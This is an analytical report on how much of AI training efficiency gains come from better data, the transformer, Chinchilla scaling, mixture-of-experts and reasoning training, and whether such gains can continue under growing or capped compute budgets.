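The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to a larger dataset that more closely matches the skills people test. Small models such as Microsoft's Phi series have improved a great deal at a fixed size and compute budget. AI companies also spend heavily on data. The data vendors Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion.

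Millidge compares the improvement in newer models to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over generations. Newer models were trained on huge numbers of synthetic mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, so they do better on tests made of similar questions. Llama 2 probably still contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, loss on random web pages would not reflect most of the improvement.

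The comparison with Llama 2 is weaker than it looks, because Qwen3 models also trained on far more tokens, up to 36 trillion compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. Millidge calls the argument "theoretically just vibes" and admits to having no detailed evidence for it.

Epoch AI agrees that better data matters a great deal, and it considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the argument that data drives progress. Compute counts usually omit the larger model used in these methods. But Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress, so it is not convinced that data explains everything.

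Millidge proposed a direct test, which was to train models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, using the same compute.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

The September 2026 experiment is close to that proposal. Gundlach and colleagues cite it when they discuss how much newer datasets might matter. The researchers chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, differ in normalization, position encoding, activation functions, optimizer settings and learning-rate schedules. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

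They trained combinations of the two at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same dataset. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens.

Because the datasets differed, the researchers compared the finished models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They converted the scores into compute-equivalent gains over the 2019 versions. The figures in the last column are for a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, except the figure for both changes together, which is the yearly rate compounded over six years.

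| What changed | Gain per year | Gain from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24× (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7× |
| Dataset | 1.51× (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0× |
| Both | 1.57× (1.49 to 1.65) | about 15× |

The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. They then predicted each score as the overall average plus one number for the recipe and one for the dataset, which explained 88% of the variance. The other 12% includes noise as well as any interaction between recipe and data, so a better dataset seems to help most recipes by a similar amount.

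*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark for training data, supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on three datasets, using five combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The datasets ranked in the same order every time, though the best dataset's lead over C4 ranged from 4.2 to 6.5 points on an average of 22 tests.

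In compute, however, the gains overlap a good deal. The newer data alone gave a 12× gain and the newer recipe alone gave 3.7×, which multiply to 44×, but the two together gave only about 15×. The recipe added just 1.25× after the data had improved, while the data added about 4× after the recipe had improved. Data therefore accounts for 52% to 92% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, depending on which change is counted first. The separate figures of 12× and 3.7× make the split look more precise than it is. The overlap may arise because a model with better data reaches the old score at a much smaller compute budget, where the newer recipe might help less.

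### What the experiment left out

The researchers list several limits. Their largest compute budget was about a thousandth of the 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, and some changes to the recipe may help only in larger models or on longer passages. They tuned little besides the learning rate, so they consider the 3.7× less certain than its error bars suggest. They tested no synthetic data or newly written expert material. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

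The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code, legal opinions and patents, scored lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the OLMES questions are in ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed that result. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it had the lower loss on educational web pages.

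OLMo-2 is a dense model, so the 3.7× doesn't include any gain from mixture-of-experts. By Tian and colleagues' formula, a design with many small experts would save roughly another 3× to 5× at similar budgets. The researchers also think much of the work on models mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible.

### Why the transformer can still have a large share

The 12× and 3.7× figures both describe progress after 2019. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the experiment does not measure the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. It also excludes the gain from rebalancing model size and data, because every combination used its own best model size.

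The move from LSTMs to transformers was probably larger than either gain, even at this small scale. Curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, an LSTM would need about 50 times as much compute as a modern transformer. This estimate is not directly comparable with the 12× because it extrapolates the LSTM's curve by about two orders of magnitude and measures loss instead of test scores. Still, data can have contributed more than model design since 2019 even if the transformer has contributed more than either since 2012.

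### Better data at larger budgets

*DataComp-LM* provides evidence from much larger models. In its main competition, entrants select training text from a 240-trillion-token pool of Common Crawl data, then train a model with a fixed recipe. Li, Fang and colleagues built a dataset this way and compared the resulting models with others of about the same size. In the table, the 6ND formula gives the compute, and random guessing scores 0 on the 53-test average.

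| Model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | MMLU | 53-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM, 7 billion parameters | 0.28 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | 50.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.8 | 34.1 |
| DataComp-LM, 7 billion, with added code and mathematics | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 63.7 | 45.4 |
| MAP-Neo, 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 57.1 | 40.4 |
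| Llama 3, 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.2 | 46.3 |

The smaller DataComp-LM run beat Llama 2 on MMLU with 7 times less compute, although it scored lower on the broader average. The larger run beat MAP-Neo, another model whose training data is public, with about 40% less compute. It also came close to Llama 3 with 6.6 times less compute.

These ratios overstate the gain from data, since Meta trained both Llama models for much longer than would minimize training compute. That choice accounts for about 1.8× of the 7× advantage over Llama 2 by the corrected Chinchilla formula, which leaves about 4×. Architecture and tokenizers may explain some of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the same study as showing that most older web datasets are within 3× of each other in efficiency, while the study claims 10× for its new dataset. So better data still seems to reduce the compute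 needed severalfold at around 10²² FLOPs, which is a thousand times the most compute used in the crossed experiment.

The saving from filtering may eventually disappear. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argues that developers should choose how strictly to filter according to their compute budget, because a strict filter leaves less text and the model has to repeat it more often. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested using no filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes for as long as it took to get the most out of each version, and measured loss on three cleaner collections of text.

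The unfiltered text was the worst choice with little compute, but it eventually beat all five filtered versions for models with 330 million parameters or more. Large models could even learn from damaged text, as adding documents with shuffled words lowered the loss after enough training.

Unfiltered text needs much more compute to beat filtered text when the pool is larger. A billion-parameter model had to go through a 670-million-token pool about once before unfiltered text beat text selected by a standard filter called RefinedWeb, and through a 10-billion-token pool about ten times. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that filtering will stop helping at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they estimate for the largest current training runs.

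Forethought cites this result as an example of an improvement that shrinks with scale, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. The 12-to-3.7 ratio at 10¹⁹ FLOPs is therefore a poor guide to the largest models, where filtering probably contributes less. The prediction of 10³⁰ is very uncertain, because the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest one tested. It also applies only to filtering a fixed stock of web pages for dense models. Developers now also add synthetic and expert-written text, and Mohri and colleagues expect that synthetic data could either delay the crossover or prevent it.

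## Adding the contributions together

Gundlach and colleagues combined the separate gains into one estimate of how much compute developers had saved by 2023. They used a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a leading model that year, and an LSTM as the reference algorithm. The total comes to about 3,360×:

| Change | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan transformer | 352× | 72% |
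| Kaplan allocation to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |

The last row combines 2× for mixture-of-experts with about 1.3× for four small changes to the transformer, such as rotary position encoding. On a logarithmic scale, mixture-of-experts accounts for about 9% of the total and the small changes for about 3%.

Only the 1.3× comes straight from an experiment. The other figures are calculations, extrapolations or estimates from earlier work.

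The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. The team suggests that better data, better tokenizers and many minor innovations could explain the difference. If its rough estimates of 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers are right, a gap of about 1.4× remains.

That near-match is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the 22,000× figure could be wrong by a factor of hundreds. Epoch AI also sees no clean way to compare the two totals, because earlier estimates ignore scale dependence and this one relies on it. The 6.5× figure is therefore a poor measure of how much innovation remains unexplained.

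### The account at small budgets

In the small experiments, at around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Multiplying this by the estimates for mixture-of-experts, data and tokenizers gives 75.8×, which is smaller than 22,000× by a factor of about 290. This shortfall led the team to test whether some gains grow with scale.

The 75.8× total includes gains from data and tokenizers, which the 3,360× total leaves out. Without those two, the small-budget total is 7.9 × 2, or about 16×, compared with 3,360× for the same innovations at the 2023 budget. The whole increase comes from the transformer, because the account treats the other gains as constant and the correction to the data split only recovers what the 2020 rule wasted.

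### Why the total fell from 21,400×

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a much larger total of 21,400×. The transformer and the Chinchilla allocation accounted for 91% of that total on a logarithmic scale. Many discussions of the paper still use these figures, which apply to the larger budgets of 2025, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs at the growth rate the team assumes.

| Version and budget | LSTM to Kaplan transformer | Kaplan to Chinchilla | Everything else | Total |
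|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 budget | 846× | nearly 10× | 2.6× | 21,400× |
| First version, 2023 budget | 725× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 6,930× |
| November 2026 version, 2023 budget | 352× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 3,360× |

The smaller budget explains the drop from 21,400× to 6,930×. The further drop to 3,360× comes entirely from the transformer's gain, which halved after Gundlach and colleagues repeated their experiments. In the new experiments, the largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million, and the team tuned learning rates at more model sizes. Their 2026 abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, still gives 6,930×.

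The transformer's measured advantage rose between versions, from 6.3× to 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and from 26× to 29× at a loss of 4.4. But between those two losses, the advantage grew by a factor of 3.7 instead of 4.1. Over the long extrapolation to 2023 budgets, that slower growth outweighed the larger starting gain.

The log shares hardly changed. The transformer and the Chinchilla allocation together accounted for 89% of the 2023 total in the first version and 88% in the new one. Log shares are stable because even a large error in a gain changes its logarithm only modestly. If the other two factors stay fixed, the transformer's share rises only from 63% to 78% across the team's range for the total, 485× to 35,860×. A share like 72% can therefore look precise even when the total is uncertain by a factor of 70.

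### Gains that overlap

Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured separately gives a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in compute from the LSTM to the modern transformer. The measured reduction is only 7.9-fold.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the small changes made after 2017. Forethought notes that multiplying their separate gains gives about 3.5×, but their combined gain was only about 1.3×. Changes can overlap when they solve the same problem. For instance, if two changes both make training more stable, the second has less instability left to remove.

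To avoid overstating the total, the team used the measured joint gain and divided it among the changes in proportion to the logarithms of their separate gains. Moving normalization before each layer saved 1.87× when tested alone but counts as only about 1.15× under this rule. The total is correct, but the division is a convention, because the experiment does not show which change lost most of its value when combined with the others.

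Multiplying the individual gains gives the correct total if researchers add the changes one at a time and compare each new model with the previous one at the same loss. The size of each gain then depends on which changes came earlier.

### The order of the changes

Suppose a model takes 120 units of compute to train. Change A alone cuts this to 40 units and change B alone cuts it to 30. Because they overlap, the two together cut it to 20 instead of 10. The total gain is 6×, but the credit for it depends on the order:

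| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | A's log share | B's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 3× | 2× | 61% | 39% |
| B first | 1.5× | 4× | 23% | 77% |

Logarithms make the order irrelevant only when each change gives the same multiplicative gain whether or not the other has been made, which is not the case here. The experiment on newer data and newer model recipes had the same problem, with the data's share ranging from 52% to 92%. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, would give A a share of 42%. This treats the two changes equally, but it is only one way to assign credit.

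In the 2023 account, for example, the reference LSTM already had a sensible balance between model size and training text. The next step is a transformer with the poor balance recommended in 2020, which Chinchilla then corrects. A developer who went directly from the LSTM to a well-balanced transformer would have gained 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300×. The total would still be 3,360×, but the transformer's share would be 88% and Chinchilla's would be zero.

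Calculating the contributions using the 2020 rule is a reasonable way to describe the history if developers followed that rule. With the lower estimate of 1.5× for the Chinchilla correction, the transformer's share would be 83%.

This route also explains why, in the first version, the transformer's gain rose only from 725× to 846× between the 2023 and 2025 budgets, although its advantage over the LSTM was expected to grow quickly with compute. The "Kaplan transformer" wastes more compute as budgets grow, which cancels most of its growing lead over the LSTM. Chinchilla's gain includes the recovery of that waste, so it rises from 3.7× to nearly 10×. Much of that rise therefore reflects the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM.

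### The compute budget

At the small budgets of the experiments, the transformer's basic design accounts for about 65% of the 16× total. Its share rises to 72% at the 2023 budget. In the first version's account for 2025, it is 68%, because Chinchilla's share has grown to 23%. The shares of mixture-of-experts and the small changes shrink as budgets grow, because their gains stay the same while the total gets larger.

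Forethought used the first version's figures to compare two measures of progress from 2017 to 2025. When compute budgets grew over the period, efficiency rose 21,400×, doubling about every seven months. When the budget was held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, efficiency rose only 155×, doubling about every 13 months. Even the slower rate mostly reflects the move from LSTMs to transformers, so it does not measure how fast transformers themselves improved.

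The first version of the paper also gave a much lower figure for 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 20×. That is less than the 32× that Moore's law, a doubling of hardware performance every two years, would give over a decade. Part of the difference from 155× probably comes from whether the LSTM or the transformer has the 10¹⁸ budget. On the current curves, the transformer's gain is 26× if the LSTM has that budget and 91× if the transformer does.

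A developer with a small budget may therefore have gained much less from the same inventions than a large company. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that new methods of this kind could widen the gap between small and large developers.

### The reference algorithm

The choice of reference model can determine whether any progress appears. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical in design, but whose training compute grows about fourfold each year. Compared with LSTMs, these models improve by 63% a year, because an LSTM's compute would have to grow almost sevenfold each year to keep up. Compared with dense transformers, their gain stays at 2× every year, so the rate of improvement is zero.

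Nobody has invented anything in either case. Someone could go on measuring rapid progress against LSTMs for as long as budgets kept growing.

The estimate of zero improvement assumes that mixture-of-experts always gives a 2× gain. The same series of models would seem to improve by about 15% a year relative to dense transformers under Tian and colleagues' formula, with 3.1% of experts active.

The reference also determines which innovations are counted. Optimizers are left out because the LSTMs were already trained with AdamW. The LSTM itself is left out because the account starts from a generic version that was available in 2012.

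In other ways the reference differs greatly from a 2012 system, because the team trained its LSTMs with plentiful web text, a 2019 tokenizer and carefully tuned learning rates. The 3,360× figure therefore mostly measures the difference between two designs trained with the same modern tools. Ho and colleagues used results from models trained with the methods and data available when each was built, which is another reason to expect the two totals to differ.

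### If mixture-of-experts is worth more than 2×

The 2× estimate for mixture-of-experts may be too low. Tian and colleagues estimated 7× at 10²² FLOPs for one design. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, an online post presenting Gundlach and colleagues' paper, suggested about 3× for models that use one in eight experts and 6× for those that use one in 32.

These numbers come from charts in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly at Apple, trained models with different sizes and shares of active experts at several fixed compute budgets. At every budget, models with a smaller share of active experts reached a lower loss, as long as the total number of parameters could grow. The best models also had fewer active parameters and trained on more text.

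According to the commenter, other studies underestimate the gain from mixture-of-experts models because they train them on the same number of tokens per active parameter as dense models. The commenter estimates that a model that uses one in eight of its experts needs about three times as many, so the same number gives it too little training text.

Abnar and colleagues found that activating fewer experts lowered loss by about the same amount at all the budgets they tested. The loss curve flattens as compute grows, so getting the same fall in loss by adding compute takes more compute at a larger budget. This is further evidence against a constant 2× gain. However, models with fewer active experts did worse on reading comprehension tests than denser models with the same loss, so a gain measured in loss may overstate the benefit for some tasks.

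The following table shows how the 2023 account changes with different values for the gain from mixture-of-experts, keeping all other gains the same. Of these calculations, only the total and the gap in the 2× row are in the paper.

| Gain from mixture-of-experts | Total gain | Transformer | Chinchilla | Mixture-of-experts | Small changes | Gap to 22,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 1,680× | 79% | 18% | 0% | 3% | 13× |
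| 2× | 3,360× | 72% | 16% | 9% | 3% | 6.5× |
| 3× | 5,040× | 69% | 15% | 13% | 3% | 4.4× |
| 7× | 11,760× | 62% | 14% | 21% | 3% | 1.9× |

If mixture-of-experts gives a 7× gain, it is the second-largest contribution, ahead of Chinchilla, and the transformer's share falls by ten percentage points even though its gain is still 352×. The combined gain then nearly matches the 22,000× estimate, but that estimate is too uncertain for the match to be a good reason to prefer the 7× figure.

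The 7× figure applies to designs with many small experts, so it may not describe the models of 2023. For a model that uses 2 of 8 full-size experts, Tian and colleagues' formula gives only about 1.5× at 10²² FLOPs, although the team tested no experts that large.

Many leading models of 2023, such as Meta's Llama 2, were dense, so they gained nothing from mixture-of-experts. The 7× gain from mixture-of-experts fits later models better, but estimates for those models should also use their larger training budgets, which would change the gains from the transformer and Chinchilla.

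## Whether the largest gains can happen again

Developers have already adopted the transformer and the Chinchilla allocation. If those two changes produced most of the saving, later savings should be smaller. The argument has four steps:

1. Most of the compute saved by 2023 came from the transformer and the Chinchilla allocation.
2. Developers can correct a bad split between model size and data only once.
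3. No later change of architecture has saved as much as the transformer did.
4. The compute needed for a given performance should therefore fall more slowly from now on.

Gundlach and colleagues accept much of this. They describe progress as long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture, and they suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. But each step of the argument needs some qualification, and the conclusion depends on what counts as a saving.

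### How much two changes explain

By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the two changes together reduced training compute by a factor of about 1,300, which is 88% of the total 3,360-fold reduction on a logarithmic scale. Their share would be 72% if the true total were 22,000-fold, and 76% if mixture-of-experts reduced compute by a factor of 7 instead of 2. In all three cases, the two changes account for most of the reduction, provided the extrapolated gain for the transformer is roughly right.

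However, that account holds the training text fixed and ends in 2023. In the September 2026 experiment that combined different recipes with different datasets, newer data alone saved 12× between 2019 and 2025, and newer recipes alone saved 3.7×. The two gains overlapped, so together they saved only about 15×. The transformer and Chinchilla contributed nothing to the 12× from data, so better data could continue to bring savings even if architecture had stopped improving.

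Gains from better data may also have a limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that developers have so far improved their data mostly by drawing on existing human ability. They filter out poor text and pay experts for material close to the best that people can produce. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. There is much less material to collect above the level of the best experts, so AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking longer about each one.

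Forethought expects progress to slow once, but not stop, when training data reaches the level of top experts. Data in many areas is already close to that level, so if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

### Correcting the split between size and data

After Chinchilla, choosing model size more precisely can save little compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model twice as large as it should be for its budget needs about 19% more compute than necessary, and one that is 20% too large needs only about 1% more. Chinchilla's advantage over the 2020 rule keeps growing, but this does not help developers who have already dropped that rule.

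Developers can make new adjustments when they want something different from a model or find another use for compute. Since 2022, they have trained small models for longer, used lower-precision numbers and moved compute into reinforcement learning.

### Smaller models trained for longer

Training a model past the Chinchilla point uses more training compute, because the developer gives up the most efficient split to get a model that is cheaper to run. The corrected formula shows how much more. This table starts from a model of Chinchilla's size and asks what smaller models would need to reach the same loss:

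| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token when in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1× |
| 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 1.3× | 0.5× |
| 17.5 billion | 30 trillion | 5.3× | 0.25× |

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. The 35-billion-parameter model therefore makes up for its extra training computation after processing roughly 2.5 trillion tokens for users, and a popular service could process that many.

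The runs behind the formula used far less text than the last row requires, so that row's numbers are only a rough guide. The formula also implies that a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach this loss, however much text it processed, because its size alone would keep the loss too high.

### Less precise numbers

Lower precision saves memory and time, but it doesn't reduce the number of training operations estimated by the 6ND formula. Developers may need more operations if rounding errors make the model learn less from each token.

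Going from 16-bit to 1-bit numbers takes four halvings. Even if chips doubled their speed with each halving and the model lost no quality, the total speedup would be 16×, and developers could not repeat it.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. Developers now use this method after the main training run to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024.

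Ho and Berg estimated the value of reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the gain was around 10×, with estimates from 1× to 100×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

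On a logarithmic scale, about half of the 10× gain came from the training and half from the extra thinking when the model is in use, or about 3× each. Only the training half is a saving of the kind that a better optimizer or architecture provides. The other half shifts cost from training to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it.

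The gain also varies by task. Around 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. It helped most in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Ho and Berg had few models to compare and had to guess which ones shared a starting point, so their 10× estimate is rough. Still, it is strong evidence that developers could find a large saving after the transformer and Chinchilla.

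Some of that saving was available because developers had spent so little on reinforcement learning before. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to scale it up to hundreds of millions and billions. A company can raise the stage's share of its training compute from 1% to 50%, a 50-fold increase, without enlarging the total budget, but only once. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget.

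OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI expected that such a drop probably would not happen again with GPT-6.

The rise of reasoning models coincided with faster progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score on an index of many benchmarks rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. That length grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and was growing 10-fold a year at the time of the forecast. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement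 learning took up a sizable part of compute spending.

Reinforcement learning resembles the Chinchilla correction in that both moved compute to where it was more useful. But reinforcement learning also gave models abilities that their earlier training had not, and researchers can keep improving the method after the allocation of compute has settled.

### Looking for another transformer

Among architectures, mixture-of-experts has come closest to matching the transformer's gain, reducing training compute by about 7× at 10²² FLOPs according to Tian and colleagues' formula. Modern recurrent networks roughly match the transformer's efficiency but don't clearly beat it. No later architecture therefore seems to have reduced compute by a factor of several hundred, as the transformer did, although the transformer's figure came from a comparison with old LSTMs that may have scaled unusually badly.

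The absence of a successor is weak evidence about the future, because the record since 2012 contains only one change of this size, and one case is not enough to estimate how often such changes occur.

A successor could also be hard to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look modest or even harmful in small tests. When their own curves are extended below about 10¹³ FLOPs, the LSTM performs better than the transformer. Nobody would choose an architecture from such small runs today, but researchers testing at 10²⁰ FLOPs would just as easily miss a method that overtakes the transformer only at 10²³.

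Larger tests are expensive. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

### Discovered once, still paying

Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM continues to grow as companies train with more compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, each tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of a transformer's reducible loss but only 14% of an LSTM's.

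The argument that the gain is one-time concerns savings over current practice, so that growing gain does not refute it. A developer who matches last year's transformer by training an identical one needs as much compute as last year.

Comparisons with much older methods could therefore hide a slowdown in discovery for years. If budgets then stopped growing, measured progress would fall at the same time, making it hard to tell that discovery had slowed earlier. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the current growth in capabilities may be "more brittle than commonly assumed" because that growth depends on both more compute and new algorithms.

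### Many small improvements

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that small improvements have not been frequent enough to keep the savings going without another innovation as large as the transformer. Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have saved less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Within that total, Byrnes allows about 3× for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5× for five smaller changes such as rotary encoding, and 2× for everything that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

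These are informal guesses. Byrnes first estimated 3× to 5×, then raised it to 10× after readers commented. But the experiments suggest a similar amount. Multiplying the 3.7× from newer recipes by the 3× to 5× for a modern mixture-of-experts at the same small budgets gives 11× to 18×, though overlap between the changes could lower that.

Byrnes treats work on software and hardware efficiency separately. Such work might make training 20× faster than it was in a hasty first version. After some months, when engineers have made the easy improvements, perhaps 3× remains. Developers have to repeat the work whenever they buy new chips or enlarge the model, but its gains cannot multiply year after year.

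Amodei, by contrast, says leading companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often around 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. He cites a rate of 1.68× a year from a 2020 paper by his team, says progress has probably sped up a good deal since, and guesses that the rate is now about 4× a year. Reaching that rate with 1.2× improvements alone would take about eight of them a year.

At 4× a year, the total saving over seven years would be about 16,000×. Allowing for a slower start, Byrnes takes Amodei to be implying at least 3,000×, and doubts it. Byrnes suggests the explanation is probably double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, communication between them brings this down to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5× improvement in its methods. But an outside observer would count all the new chips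 as growth in compute, so multiplying that growth by the 1.5× would count the same progress twice.

Amodei's wording supports part of this objection. He notes that the 1.68× excludes hardware and the efficiency of running models on it, then guesses 4× for the present, which suggests that the 4× includes both. If so, the 4× measures the fall in the cost of training and is not comparable with a saving in FLOPs. In the estimate Byrnes uses, better chips alone raise the number of FLOPs per dollar by about 30% a year. Removing that gain would reduce the 4× to about 3×.

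Overlap between improvements could reduce it further, but a company avoids this problem by testing each new idea on top of its current recipe, as the leading companies presumably do.

Amodei has far more experience training models than Byrnes, but he has not published the measurements behind his estimate. His essay was about export controls on chips, and he used the 4× trend to argue that a Chinese model's low cost was unsurprising. The published experiments fit Byrnes's account of core algorithms better, but they provide little evidence of what companies have found and kept secret.

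### New methods at larger budgets

Forethought questions whether the past is a good guide to future gains. It suggests that each range of budgets may have its own set of methods, which are useless or unnoticeable at smaller budgets. As budgets grow, researchers would then reach new sets of methods before they had exhausted the old ones. If all improvements came from one fixed set, researchers would use up the best ones and progress would slow.

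On this view, delay can make a discovery more valuable, since a method that saves 3× at today's budgets might save 100× at much larger ones. Delay also makes the discovery easier to find. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Someone who then built a bad version might get a 100× gain over the LSTM, instead of the 1,000× from a good version, and would almost certainly notice it.

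Reinforcement learning for reasoning may help large models more than small ones. A model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and a very small model might solve almost none. Forethought cites reports that small models also stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Epoch AI also thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, and Forethought calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

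By contrast, strict data filtering helps less as budgets grow, and may eventually do harm. The theory of separate pools explains why progress might continue but doesn't predict that it will, because nobody knows what the next pool contains. Forethought concludes that scale dependence could either lower or raise a forecast of progress at constant compute. Past progress at a fixed budget was slower than it had seemed, but future budgets might allow methods quite unlike past ones.

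### The pace in late 2026

Progress does not appear to have slowed at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR drew on internal performance data, compute figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster pace, and it tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) summarizes these findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

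The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

These results are evidence against a general slowdown, but they measure how fast models improve rather than how much training compute each improvement saves. They also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, on which reinforcement learning works best. If AI systems speed up research, companies may find small improvements sooner than in the past, but they won't necessarily find larger ones.

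So far, AI systems seem to be much better at assisting research than at inventing training methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent AI systems to develop a technique as good as one that human researchers had just published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The systems had not seen the published paper, and they had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement in performance.

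Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its progress. In October 2026, it reported steady improvement and no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It attributed one new model's unusually high score to more compute and organizational investment. In a late November interview, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October account deserves more weight than an interview remark because it rests on internal measurements.

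### If governments capped training compute

A limit on the size of training runs would test how much progress depends on growing budgets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Forethought discusses, recommends a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOPs per run. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate a cap would soon lose its effect, so the proposal would also restrict research into algorithms.

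Past savings at a fixed budget were much smaller than that. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' account, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400× with growing budgets and 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs by Epoch AI's estimate, or 500 times the proposed limit. The table shows how long it would take to train an equally capable model within the limit at different rates of progress:

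| Assumed rate | Gain per year | Years to save 500× |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal's assumption | 3× | 6 |
| Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 2017 to 2025 | 1.9× | 10 |
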